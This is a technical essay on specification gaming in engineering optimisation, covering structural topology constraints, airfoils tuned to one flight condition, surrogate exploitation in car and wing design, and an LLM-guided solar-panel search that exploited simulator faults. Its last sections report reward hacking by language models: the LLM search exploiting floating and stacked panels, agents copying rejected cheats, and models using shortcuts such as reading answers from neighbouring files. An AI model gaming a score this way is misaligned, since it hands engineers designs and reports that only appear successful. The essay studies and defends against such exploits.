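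Stress limits can also prevent a search from reaching good designs. As an element's density falls, the material around it continues to stretch it, so the stress computed for the solid material inside it doesn't fall to zero. The program therefore treats the element as overstressed even when almost nothing of it remains. The limit should cease to apply at zero density, but a gradient-based search can't cross that jump. In a textbook problem with three bars, the search stops at a mass of 1.5 because it still enforces the limit for a bar it has already removed. Without that limit, the mass could fall to 0.71.

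The usual repair multiplies the computed stress by a factor, such as √ρ, that falls smoothly to zero as density does. The search can then remove elements, but the program understates stress at intermediate densities. With √ρ, it understates stress by half at a density of 0.25. Programs also save time by combining the stresses of all the elements into one number, (Σσᵢᴾ)^(1/P), which approaches the highest stress as P grows. For 10,000 elements under equal stress and P = 8, this number is 3.2 times the true maximum. An engineer therefore has to recompute the stresses on the final shape.

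### Loads that the engineer left out

None of these repairs adds a load that the engineer forgot. Suppose that a structure must hold a load P at a height h above the ground, which can support it anywhere. The engineer specifies only the vertical load and allows a volume V of material with stiffness E. The best design is a vertical bar directly under the load, with a compliance of

C₀ = P²h² / (EV).

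If the bar has a pin joint at each end, the slightest sideways push tips it over. A bar fixed to the ground would resist by bending, but only weakly. If it has a square cross-section and is 20 times as tall as it is wide, it is 1,600 times more flexible sideways than lengthwise. The pinned and fixed bars get the same score because it is calculated with only a vertical load.

Now let two equal bars run from the load to the ground, leaning outwards at an angle θ from the vertical and using the same total volume. Their compliance is

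C₀ / cos⁴θ under the vertical load P, and
C₀ (H/P)² / (sin²θ cos²θ) under a sideways load H.

The first expression is smallest at θ = 0, where the two bars merge into one, but the second is infinite there. The best angle therefore depends on which loads the engineer specifies. These figures illustrate this for a sideways load of a tenth of P.

| What the engineer minimises | Best angle | Vertical load alone | Sideways load alone | Both together |
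|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance under the vertical load | 0° | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited |
| The worse of the two separate compliances | 5.7° | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| Compliance with both loads acting together | 14.6° | 1.14 | 0.17 | 1.31 |

*Compliance in units of C₀, for pin-jointed bars.*

Protecting the frame against the sideways load can increase its vertical compliance by as little as 2%. However, the engineer must list both loads and state whether they can act together. If they do, the frame designed for separate loads is 56% more compliant than the best one.

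In the density method, each additional load case adds a load vector f but leaves the stiffness matrix unchanged. *Robust and stochastic compliance-based topology optimization with finitely many loading scenarios* (2021) sets up the problem this way. Other robust formulations let a load vary within a range, such as a force that may act anywhere on a surface, and optimise for the worst case. These formulations protect only against the variations the engineer describes. For example, the two leaning bars stand in one plane, so a push at right angles to that plane would still knock them over.

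### Buckling, fatigue and manufacture

Standard compliance calculations also leave out buckling, in which a slender member under compression suddenly bends sideways. Sigmund and Petersson note that one thick bar in pure tension is exactly as good as several thin bars with the same total area. The usual calculation gives the same result in compression because it assumes small deformations and so does not model the bars bowing.

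Splitting a bar into thinner ones can greatly reduce its buckling load without changing its compliance. A pin-ended bar of length L buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is Young's modulus and I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending and equals A²/12 for a square of area A. If a designer splits the bar into nine separate square bars with the same total area, each has an I of (A/9)²/12, and together they buckle at a ninth of the original load. A finer mesh can therefore give a design a slightly better score but a much lower buckling load. To prevent this, the program must compute the structure's buckling load at every step, or the engineer must at least set a minimum thickness and check buckling afterwards.

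Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads. It depends on the highest local stresses, whereas compliance is summed over the whole part, so a small sharp corner barely changes it. For many welded steel joints, design codes assume that fatigue life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress range, so a 26% larger stress range halves the life. In his 1997 paper, Sigmund lists a stress limit as important for preventing fatigue but leaves it out because nobody had yet worked out how to include one. He instead limited the movement at the input, which controls stress indirectly. A minimum width for gaps also helps, since it rounds the inside corners where cracks tend to start.

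The part must also be manufacturable. A mould must come off a cast part without damage, which rules out enclosed holes. A 3D-printed metal part can fail during the build because uneven heating and cooling leave stresses inside it. *Elastoplastic inherent strain-based topology optimization for residual stress reduction* (2026) includes these stresses in the optimisation. Such constraints narrow the range of possible designs, so the computed stiffness can only stay the same or fall.

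In some processes, the numerical repairs also describe the manufacturing. Electron-beam lithography draws tiny patterns by exposing a polymer layer to a beam. The beam spreads as it enters the layer, much as a density filter blurs a design, and a solvent then removes material above a certain exposure, as a projection does. Lazarov and colleagues explain that a designer can use the density fields directly as production settings, so nobody has to redraw the result.

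### Learned generators

The optimisation loop needs many simulations for every new set of loads. To avoid this, researchers train neural networks on finished designs to propose a layout directly from the loads, supports and permitted volume. A network can learn what good designs look like without learning to satisfy the constraints exactly.

Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) tested three basic generators on a beam problem from *EngiBench*, their collection of engineering problems with simulators and datasets. The problem limited the amount of material. A generator that received the limit as an input broke it in 68% of its designs on average, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a design step by step, did so in 99.8%. The third generator broke it in 94%, which is unsurprising because it never received the limit. Some beams also had disconnected members. These tests were demonstrations,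 and the rates don't show how far a typical design exceeded the limit.

In the same work, Felten and colleagues tested surrogate models for a power converter, an electronic circuit that changes one voltage to another. An evolutionary algorithm used the surrogates' predictions to search for good designs. When the researchers ran the designs it found through the circuit simulator, the results differed sharply from the predictions in all ten runs.

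Newer generators perform much better, but their published averages can exclude the worst failures. *TopoMamba* (2026) leaves out designs with a compliance error above 1,000%, which are more than 11 times as flexible as the reference, and describes this exclusion as common practice. If 98 of 100 designs have an error of 5% and two have an error of 3,000%, the average is about 65% with the two failures and 5% without them. Both averages are useful, but an engineer also needs to know that two of the 100 designs failed. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) averages over all the designs, reports the share with errors above 30% and checks separately for floating material.

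A generator can also lower compliance by using more material than the engineer allowed. In the vertical bar above, 5% more material cuts compliance by almost 5%. *TopoStyle* (2026), a design tool that lets users influence the shape, explicitly gives compliance priority over volume. *Trajectory-Aware Flow Matching for Topology Optimisation* (2026) found that some generated designs had lower compliance than the reference when simulated again. It reports compliance both with and without enforcing the volume limit, so readers can tell whether lower compliance comes from a better design or from extra material.

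Larger training sets have made generators less dependent on familiar problems. In *Optimize Any Topology*, Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025) note that earlier models had learned from at most 210 arrangements of loads and supports, and often failed on new ones. They trained theirs on 2.2 million flat structures. In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to three dimensions with 501,865 structures. Their model proposes a design 45 times as fast as the conventional program, taking 1.2 seconds instead of 55 on the same hardware. However, a proposal needs ten steps of ordinary optimisation to come within 5% of the conventional program's compliance, and with those steps the method is only 3.65 times as fast.

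The extra steps correct errors in the generator, but they have the same objective that Chen and colleagues used to make every training structure, which was to minimise compliance under a volume limit. Even if a network reproduced those structures perfectly, its designs would not be optimised to resist buckling or fatigue.

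## Wings and cars shaped for low drag

A wing has to work over a range of speeds and loads. Optimising it for only one flight condition can improve it there and make it worse at neighbouring conditions. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, showed how this happens even when the simulator computes the flow correctly. When a neural surrogate replaces the flow simulator, the search can also exploit the surrogate's errors.

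### Airfoils tuned to one flight condition

Drela started from an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) he had designed in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. His optimiser reshaped the surface by adding waves of different lengths. With 40 waves and only the lift held fixed, it produced an airfoil too thin to build. He then fixed the thickness at two points and the angles of the leading and trailing edges. He also had to fix the pitching moment, the airfoil's tendency to twist nose-down, because the optimiser kept increasing it, which would have required a heavier wing structure.

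With these constraints, the optimiser minimised drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient is lift divided by wing area and by the pressure of the oncoming air, so an aircraft needs a higher one when it flies slowly. Drela reports a 13% reduction in drag, although the drag values he prints imply 16%. As he allowed more waves, the range of lift in which the optimised airfoil had less drag than the original narrowed. With 40 waves the range had almost disappeared, and the original airfoil was better for practical flying.

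The gain came from a small bump that filled a bubble of slow air on the wing. Such bubbles form at the low speeds of a human-powered aircraft, when smooth flow separates from the wing, becomes turbulent and reattaches, and they add drag. However, the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the flow separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble than on a smooth wing. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent ahead of the bump, which increased friction and soon led to a stall.

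This is an underspecified objective. Drela writes that the optimiser gave "the demonstrably correct answer" to a badly formulated problem. He tried to fix the problem by adding flight conditions, first minimising a weighted average of the drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5. The new airfoil had two bumps, one for each condition, and drag still rose between those two lift coefficients. With six conditions, the airfoil had six bumps. The rises in drag were much smaller, and it slightly outperformed the original over the lower part of its lift range, but its curves would have been hard to build in a human-powered aircraft.

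Adding a few conditions only moves the bumps, because the score doesn't include drag between the chosen conditions. Suppose the bubble travels across 30% of the upper surface as lift changes, and the narrowest bump the optimiser can make covers 2.5% of the surface. With about 12 evenly spaced conditions, the bumps would sit side by side and merge into a smooth shape. If the optimiser can make bumps half as wide, it needs about 24 conditions. Drela therefore concludes that the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design parameters. This takes a lot of computation, since each condition needs its own simulation. Allowing fewer waves reduces the computation but may exclude good designs.

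He found the same pattern in an airfoil for a jet flying near the speed of sound. When he optimised it at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound), the optimiser removed a shock wave and cut the drag coefficient by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. Optimising for four Mach numbers between 0.68 and 0.76 produced a more useful airfoil with much fainter bumps. He still had to revise the constraints, because an earlier version fixed the thickness at only one point and the optimiser thinned the rest of the region where a jet needs room for its main structural beam.

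### Following a surrogate beyond its data

Once engineers have trained a surrogate on CFD runs for a set of shapes, they can compute how its predicted drag would change with every design parameter and move the shape in the direction that lowers it:

x′ = x − η∇f(x),

where x holds the parameters, f is the predicted drag and η sets the size of the step. The prediction is the true drag D plus an error e, so ∇f = ∇D + ∇e, and the search follows the slope of the error as readily as that of the drag. Training keeps e small near the simulated shapes but does little to limit it elsewhere. Many papers call the result surrogate exploitation, which is a kind of simulator exploit.

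An example with one parameter shows how large the effect can be. Let the true drag coefficient be

D(x) = 0.300 − 0.100x + 0.100x²,

and let the CFD runs cover only x from 0 to 0.3. A straight line through the two ends of this range, f(x) = 0.300 − 0.070x, is never wrong by more than 0.8% within it. If the search follows the line to x = 1, the predicted drag is 0.230, a reduction of 23%. The true drag there is 0.300, the same as at the start. A neural network extrapolates less simply than a straight line, but it can fail in the same way.

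### Small errors on airfoils

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) contains 103 aerodynamic design tasks in eight categories, including airfoils, delta wings, a combat drone and a passenger car. Every category has a surrogate, and most also have a slower simulator for checking results. Of the benchmark's eight optimisers, two follow gradients, three search without them, and three use language models to propose designs. An optimiser's rank in one category was almost unrelated to its rank in another. The average rank correlation was 0.013, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

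One task is a version of Drela's six-condition Daedalus problem, with only 18 shape parameters and a limit on surface waviness. The surrogate, NeuralFoil, was trained on tens of millions of runs of XFOIL, a fast conventional airfoil simulator. For the best designs from the top four optimisers, NeuralFoil's drag predictions were within 0.5% of XFOIL's, and both tools ranked the designs in the same order.

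A task with a single flight condition was harder on the surrogate. The goal was to maximise the ratio of lift to drag. Without further constraints, the highest predictions, between 400 and 700, belonged to meaningless shapes for which NeuralFoil's own confidence score fell towards zero. Fazliani and colleagues therefore changed the score to

L/D − 500 Σvₖ,

where vₖ is the fraction by which a design violates constraint k. One of the constraints requires a confidence above 0.9. Violating any constraint completely now costs more than the largest gain a valid design had achieved in early trials.

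After a final round of refinement, the best designs from four optimisers all had a predicted ratio of about 360. XFOIL gave about 327, 9% less. NeuralFoil's average error in drag can be as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow. The two errors aren't strictly comparable, because the ratio also includes the error in lift, but the difference is in the direction that selection would produce. The optimisers had pushed the designs to the edge of the region where the surrogate's confidence was high.

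### Cars with drooping rears

The goal of the car task was an estate car with the lowest drag coefficient, which is the drag force divided by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air and by a reference area. The optimisers could change 20 parameters, such as the car's size, the angle of its bonnet and the position of its rear window, constrained only by an upper and a lower bound on each. The surrogate was trained on 1,200 CFD runs and had an average error of 2.6% for this type of body.

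Every optimiser produced designs with very low predicted drag. The four that Fazliani and colleagues analysed most closely all produced the same shape, with a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065, whereas most production cars have coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. The rear of the car drooped until it almost touched the road.

Part of this reduction comes from the scoring formula. The optimisers could shrink the whole car to 80% of its normal size, but the formula always divided by the same reference area of 2.37 square metres. A car shrunk to 80% has 64% of the frontal area and roughly 64% of the drag force, so its reported coefficient falls by about 36% without any improvement in shape. The winning car was at this minimum size. Dividing by its actual, smaller area would raise its coefficient to about 0.10, which is still implausibly low, so errors in the surrogate probably account for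 much of the rest of the reduction.

ShapeBench's diagnostics run fixed checks, then pass the results and images of the predicted flow to a language model for a written assessment. In a report on one winning car, all three geometry checks raised warnings. Sixteen of the 20 parameters lay within 5% of a bound, and both the combination of body angles and the combination of size, width and length were extreme. The car passed all the aerodynamic checks, but these were too loose to catch it. One accepted any drag coefficient from 0 to 1.5, and another allowed a lift force of up to 200,000 newtons, more than ten times the weight of a typical car. The language model's assessment cited the lost ground clearance visible in the images, and rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high and the car's physical credibility as low.

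The car satisfied every bound, but the surrogate's training data almost certainly contained nothing like it. If a design's 20 parameters are spread evenly between their bounds, about two will lie within 5% of a bound, and the chance that 16 or more will is about 3 in 10 trillion. The 20 parameters also have more than a million combinations of upper and lower bounds, too many for 1,200 simulations to cover.

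Fazliani and colleagues propose a minimum rear ground clearance as an explicit constraint. A real car needs one in any case, but it may not stop the exploitation. In their blended-wing task, where the body and wings of an aircraft merge, optimisers that minimised total drag chose a very short, broad shape with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004. Classical wing theory gives a minimum for the drag that comes from producing lift,

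C_L² / (πA),

where C_L is the lift coefficient and A the aspect ratio, roughly the wing's span divided by its average width. With C_L = 0.206 and A = 1.02, this minimum is about 0.013, more than three times the total the surrogate predicted. When the researchers required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5, the optimisers moved to a different extreme shape with a predicted drag of 0.006 to 0.007. The minimum for that aspect ratio is 0.005, which leaves almost nothing for friction and the other sources of drag.

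The evidence for exploitation in the car task is less direct. The researchers couldn't simulate the winning cars because of the licence for the original CFD software. Instead, they tightened the bounds and found that even more parameters ended up at their limits. They took this as a sign that the surrogate has no credible best design inside the bounds, but the same thing could happen with a perfect simulator if the true best design lay outside them. The implausible drag value and the visible shape are stronger evidence.

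### Recomputing the winner in CFD

Other studies have simulated their winning designs and found that the surrogate was nearly right. *CANTO* (Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) trained a surrogate on the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape with six adjustable dimensions. It then followed the surrogate's gradient to lower drag while limiting lift and requiring a minimum volume. The predictions for the optimised shapes were within 2.2% of CFD, and drag was 4.4% to 20.4% lower than for the best shapes in the dataset that met the same constraints. The search stayed within the range of each dimension in the dataset. Six dimensions have only 64 combinations of minimum and maximum values, so simulations can cover the space far better than in the 20-parameter car task.

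Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) worked with more realistic cars in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization*. Their surrogate contains several small networks, called experts, and another network that sets each expert's weight for a given shape. They trained and tested it on 450 CFD results, 150 each for a people carrier, an SUV and a sedan. On shapes not used in training, its average error was 1.16%, and it ranked 94% of pairs correctly by drag. The optimiser could make only limited changes to about five regions of each car, such as the edge of the bonnet and the rear spoiler.

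| Car | Drag before | Predicted after | CFD after | Predicted reduction | CFD reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carrier | 0.3213 | 0.2905 | 0.2875 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| SUV, first attempt | 0.3645 | 0.3389 | 0.3486 | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| SUV, after retraining | 0.3645 | 0.3397 | 0.3355 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Sedan | 0.3096 | 0.2966 | 0.2967 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Unfamiliar sedan | 0.2745 | 0.2599 | 0.2541 | 5.3% | 7.4% |

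*Drag coefficients from Fan and colleagues. The predicted reductions follow from their figures.*

In three of the five rows, CFD gave a lower drag than the surrogate had predicted, so a search doesn't always end on a design whose drag the surrogate underestimates. The first attempt at the SUV did, and although the error was only 2.8% of the total drag, it was 38% of the predicted improvement. Fan and colleagues accept a checked design if the prediction is within 2.5% of CFD and CFD confirms some improvement. For a car like the sedan, whose drag fell by only about 4%, a 2.5% error would be more than half the gain. Engineers should therefore compare the error with the gain as well as with the total drag.

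The unfamiliar sedan had a body shape absent from the original training data. Without training on any examples of it, the surrogate had an average error of 14.9% on variants of the car, twice the drag reduction that the optimiser eventually achieved. Before optimising the car, the researchers simulated 150 variants and trained an additional expert on 120 of them, which brought the error down to 1.8%.

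### Keeping the search near its data

A shape prior restricts the search to shapes that resemble existing designs. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026) built such a prior from as few as 50 airfoils. One network learns to represent each shape as a short list of numbers, and a diffusion model learns which lists correspond to plausible shapes. Engineers can steer the generator with formulas for properties such as thickness, without retraining it.

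Wei and colleagues also used the generator to choose training data for a surrogate, and report that airfoils generated to suit the task improved both the surrogate and the designs optimised with it. This is plausible because the simulation budget then goes to shapes like those the search will evaluate. A prior can exclude good unconventional shapes, as can any restriction on the search. For turbine blades, the training set consisted of 75 blades interpolated from six. A prior also can't make up for a missing flight condition, so a smooth, familiar-looking airfoil could still perform well at only one speed.

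A trust region limits how far the search may move before the next CFD run. In the one-parameter example, suppose the search starts at x = 0.3, where the drag is 0.279, and may move by at most 0.3. At x = 0.6 the surrogate predicts 0.258, but CFD gives 0.276. The drag fell by only a seventh of the predicted amount, so the program shrinks the region and updates the surrogate. A parabola through the three CFD results at 0, 0.3 and 0.6 then puts the minimum at x = 0.5, where the true drag is 0.275. The method finds the exact answer here only because the true curve is a parabola, but it generally catches a bad prediction after one step.

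A search can penalise unfamiliar designs by minimising f(x) + κu(x), where u estimates the surrogate's uncertainty and κ sets how cautious to be. ShapeBench's confidence requirement for airfoils works similarly. Fan and colleagues instead use uncertainty to decide when to run CFD. They measure it as a design's distance from the training average in the surrogate's internal representation of shapes, and they run CFD on any winning design farther out than 60% of the training designs. On their test shapes, large errors rarely coincided with low uncertainty. But those shapes came from the same families as the training data, and an optimiser may find an odd shape that the surrogate represents as an ordinary one.

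This check flagged the SUV. The researchers simulated more shapes close to that design, retrained the surrogate and restarted the search over the full range. The new best design had 3.8% less drag in CFD than the old one, so retraining improved the car as well as the prediction, although this is a single case. Retraining also requires extra simulations, which the surrogate was meant to reduce.

### Wind-tunnel evidence

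Recomputing a design in CFD can't expose an error that the CFD solver shares with the surrogate's training data. Leibovici and colleagues checked their shapes with the same setup that had produced their dataset. Fan and colleagues also used one setup throughout. They showed that refining the mesh changed the drag of a representative sedan by only 0.29%, but this is verification and doesn't establish that the solver's turbulence model matches real air.

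The wind-tunnel comparisons in these studies cover only ordinary shapes. Fazliani and colleagues cite an error of about 1% against wind-tunnel measurements for the CFD data behind the car task, compared with more than 5% for earlier datasets. This supports the accuracy of the training data but not the predictions for the drooping cars, which nobody simulated in CFD or tested in a wind tunnel. Drela compared the computed pressures on his original jet airfoil with measurements, but judged the optimised versions by simulation alone.

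His bumps show why the optimised shape needs its own test. Each bump just reaches the layer of separated flow at the point where the simulator predicts the flow will become turbulent. On a real wing, dirt or a slightly uneven surface can make the flow turbulent earlier, which would put the bump in the wrong place even at the flight condition the optimiser designed it for.

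## Solar panel structures designed by a language model

The optimisers that shaped the cars and wings could only adjust a fixed list of dimensions. A language model can rewrite the program that draws the shape, so it can produce many more designs and can exploit a fault in the simulator in many more ways. Michael Brenner, Lizzie Dorfman and John Platt of Google describe a search that works this way in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*.

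### The task and the simulator

A horizontal solar panel collects little energy when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and the panel receives only 34% (cos 70°) of the light it would receive facing the sun. Large solar farms turn their panels during the day, but this is impractical on most houses. In 2012, a team led by Bernardi proposed fixed three-dimensional structures with panels facing several directions. One of them, the open cube, has panels on its floor and four walls but no lid.

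The Google team gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, a coding agent, and asked it to reproduce the results. The agent found the original simulator online, got the old code running and matched the published figures. The simulator covers one day, 21 June 2011, in six-minute steps.

1. It computes the direction of the sun.
2. It divides every panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow.
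3. It computes the power from each panel's lit area, P = T(θ) I A η cos θ.
4. It follows the reflected light to one more panel.

Here θ is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel, I is the intensity of direct sunlight, A is the lit area, and η is the efficiency of the cells, set at 12%. T(θ) is the share of light that enters the panel instead of reflecting. With the study's optical constants, a panel reflects 14% of head-on light and 25% of light arriving at 70°. Some of the reflected light can land on another wall of the structure.

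A second system searched for better structures by prompting a language model to write a function that returns the corner coordinates of a set of triangular panels. It scored each set by its energy output over the day. The model received earlier programs with their scores and wrote modified versions, about 200 per search. The prompt required every corner to lie inside a box 20 metres on each side.

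### Floating panels and missing shadows

The first search produced structures that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated without support, which let light pass beneath them to the panels below. The simulator traced light around floating panels as usual but did not model gravity, so this can be described as a gap in either the simulated world or the objective.

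Floating can't explain the whole score, however. Let u, e and n be the sizes of the upward, east–west and north–south components of a line of length 1 pointing at the sun. A cube-shaped box with sides of length s intercepts a beam of sunlight with a cross-section of

s²(u + e + n),

while a flat panel on the same base intercepts s²u. Adding this up over the day, with the study's formula for the intensity of sunlight, shows that a box absorbing every ray that entered it would yield only about 2.6 times as much as the flat panel. Panels inside the box can't collect more than that, whether they float or not. To reach four times, the simulator must also have counted some light more than once or accepted panels outside the box.

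Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed a patch. The patch starts from the panels that touch the ground, moves to every panel that shares a corner with one of them, and continues until it finds no more. If any panels remain unreached, the structure loses most of its score. This removes loose parts but is a weak test of support, because a large panel attached at a single corner passes. Topology optimisation programs had a similar flaw when they treated two elements touching at one node as a working joint.

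The next search again found high-scoring designs, this time with slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The top panel in a real stack shades the rest, but the simulator missed the panel above when the gap was tiny, so several panels could collect the same light. Ray tracers commonly ignore anything very close to a ray's starting point, because rounding errors would otherwise make a panel shade itself, and this would produce the fault. Slivers may also have benefited from the sampling in step 2, since a strip that passes between the centres of the cells casts no shadow on them. The team added a penalty for overlapping panels, which rules out the shapes that revealed the fault, but other shapes can still exploit it unless someone also corrects the ray tracer.

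Some designs placed panels outside the permitted box, where nothing shaded them. The evaluator now returns a yield of zero if any corner lies outside the box.

The simulator also contained errors that people had introduced years earlier. Antigravity found that the code calculated refraction for reflected light before updating the optical properties of the surface it hit. The team also fixed an error that let single-sided panels absorb direct light, presumably through their backs. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt call these errors small, and they may well have been for a few simple shapes chosen by people. The errors remained even though the 2012 study had combined its calculations with experiments.

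### Yields after the patches

With the patches in place, the team ran a separate search for each of three limits on total panel area.

| Structure | Panel area, as a multiple of the base | Daily yield (mW·h) | Relative to flat panel | Relative to open cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1012.3 | 1.00 | 45% |
| Tilted sawtooth | up to 3 | 1837.8 | 1.82 | 81% |
| High table | up to 3 | 2011.8 | 1.99 | 89% |
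| Open cube (2012) | 5 | 2265.3 | 2.24 | 100% |
| South-facing cavity | up to 5 | 2330.5 | 2.30 | 103% |
| Tilted waffle | up to 20 | 2314.1 | 2.29 | 102% |

*Yields from Brenner, Dorfman and Platt. The ratios follow from them.*

The high table has east and west walls joined by a flat roof. It yields 11% less energy than the open cube but uses 40% less panel area. The cavity is open to the south, with a dividing wall down the middle, and yields 2.9% more energy than the cube with the same panel area. The first, false designs appeared to yield about 4,050 mW·h, or 79% more than the cube, so almost all of the apparent improvement on the human design was an error.

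Even the remaining 2.9% is uncertain, because smaller cells or shorter time steps might change either yield by a few per cent and reverse their ranking. The paper doesn't report testing this.

The waffle, a grid of 24 partitions, had up to four times the cavity's panel area and still yielded less. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt take this as a sign of a physical limit, but the comparison doesn't establish one. The cavity also satisfies the looser area limit, so the search missed a better design. The energy calculation is better evidence of a physical limit. The cavity already collects 89% of what a perfectly absorbing box would, so more panels could add little.

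### Requirements missing from the score

The yields are tiny because they correspond to a flat panel about 35 millimetres wide, although the prompt specifies a 20-metre box. Light rays behave the same way at either size, so the ratios still hold, but nearly everything about building the structure depends on its size.

Wind, for example, exerts a pressure of about 550 pascals at 30 metres per second, so a wall 2 metres square would have to resist a force roughly equal to the weight of 225 kilograms. A panel lying flat on the roof avoids most of this force. The simulator's panels also have no thickness, frame, wiring or access for cleaning, and nothing in the search favoured designs that left room for them.

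Optimising for one day has the same drawback as optimising Drela's airfoil for one flight condition. On 21 June, the scored day, the sun in Boston is north of the east–west line for almost seven of the day's 15 hours, whereas in December it never is. The waffle's partitions lean 19° to match the noon sun on 21 June, but on 21 December the noon sun is 66° from the vertical. The team chose a single day for illustration, and the score could easily be changed to cover the whole year.

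The score also counts only direct sunlight. Including diffuse light would not necessarily lower these structures' scores. Under a uniformly grey sky, each wall of a cube is exposed to half the sky, so the four walls and the top together receive 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 times as much light as a flat panel the size of the base. Diffuse light could still change the ranking of the designs, because walls that face each other block part of the sky.

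Electrical losses are more likely to reduce the structures' advantage. Cells wired in series carry the same current, so a shaded cell limits the others. This affects a structure whose walls are sunlit at different times of day more than a flat panel, and the simulator does not model it.

Cost-effectiveness depends on whether roof space or panels are scarcer. Three flat panels side by side would yield 3,037 mW·h, 50% more than the high table, which has the same panel area. The structures gain only by catching light that would otherwise fall beside them, so they shade their neighbours. If an owner covered a roof with a ten-by-ten grid of cube-shaped structures, their maximum yield would fall from 2.6 to about 1.3 times that of a flat panel covering the same area.

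### Patch and repeat

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt present their procedure as a general workflow. The search proposes designs, the simulator scores them, Antigravity and a human expert look for results that break the laws of physics, Antigravity writes a patch, and the search starts again. The advantages are that the search finds faults nobody had thought to test for and a coding agent can write a patch quickly.

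Its weakness is that the reviewers have to notice each exploit. Floating panels are obvious in a picture, and a fourfold gain invites suspicion. A fault worth 3% would not stand out in either way, yet it would be enough to put a design ahead of the open cube. When a search stops producing absurd results, either the exploits have gone or the remaining ones look plausible. The paper doesn't report how often the agent and the expert each caught an exploit that the other missed, so it gives no estimate of how many both missed.

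Engineers could measure this by planting small faults in a solar simulator. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) similarly inserts known shortcuts into computing tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. If engineers planted ten faults and reviewers caught only the six that produced strange shapes, the reviewers' approval of an ordinary-looking winning design would not be good evidence that it was sound.

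Before restarting the search, engineers can also take the simple precaution of clearing its history of designs that used an exploit, since a language model that revises earlier programs might pick up the exploit even from a rejected one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These experiments did not involve physical design.

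Another approach is to correct designs before they are simulated. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to lay out particle detectors. A fixed program sorted the layers of each proposal, removed overlaps and cut anything beyond the budget before scoring. The same step would have kept stacked solar panels out of the ray tracer, but only if someone had already thought to forbid them.

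### Testing the task without a model

Many scoring faults can be found before any search begins. In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) built tasks in which language models design instruments that direct neutron beams at a sample. They tried to exploit their own scoring and found nine faults, several of which let a design pass without solving the problem. In one task, a rule that always chose the largest permitted pinholes passed 8 of 25 cases, once with 11,992 times the target signal. Neutrons had leaked around the block that should have stopped the direct beam, and the detector counted them as signal. An upper limit on the width of the measured pattern could not catch the leak, because leakage made the pattern narrower.

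Their scoring includes a physical ceiling like the one for the solar box. Passive optics can't make a neutron beam denser than its source, so the intensity I at a detector must satisfy

I ≤ Φ A Ω Δλ,

where Φ is the brightness of the source, A the detector's area, Ω the range of directions it accepts and Δλ the range of wavelengths. The program rejects designs that exceed this limit by more than 10%. The rule needs enough simulated neutrons to be reliable: one legitimate design appeared to exceed the limit by 14% when the detector had recorded only 250 events, but fell just below it with ten times as many simulated rays.

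Ding and Do then tested whether each type of task could be passed without a model. They tried fixed answers, simple rules that copied numbers from the prompt, and each case's solution on all the other cases. They rejected a type if the best fixed answer might pass more than 20% of cases, allowing for sampling error, or if a copying rule worked.

They adopted this test after a misleading result, in which training raised a small language model's pass rate on one task from 18.0% to 98.7%. The prompt stated two limits, and a rule that just copied them into the design passed 96.3% of cases, so the model might have learned only to copy them. In an earlier version of the task, the targets were so easy that untrained models passed 80% to 93% of cases, and in a third version a simple rule passed 56%.

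The numerical test missed the fourth faulty design because that design's best fixed answer passed only 10.7%. In a quarter of its cases, the target came from a hidden instrument that filtered nothing, so any sufficiently transparent instrument would match it. Ding and Do noticed this by checking how often the passing designs repeated one another. The fixed-answer test can also miss a fault if it tries too few answers. On one task, the best fixed answer on a coarse grid of settings passed 12%, but another between the grid points passed 51%.

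Similar tests would have worked for the solar simulator. Two identical panels a tenth of a millimetre apart should produce hardly more energy than one, and a panel far outside the box should produce none. Both tests take minutes and need no language model. They cover only the faults that someone thinks of, so they complement the patch-and-repeat workflow rather than replace it.

Ding and Do also changed what they rewarded. The tasks they kept for training require the model to match a target, such as a beam of a certain width, so inflating the intensity does not increase the reward. This works well for measuring skill, but an engineer who wants the most energy from a roof still has to maximise a quantity.

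### How often language models game their tasks

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely between models and tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a required step or reading the answers from a neighbouring file. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, did so in 0.6% of runs.

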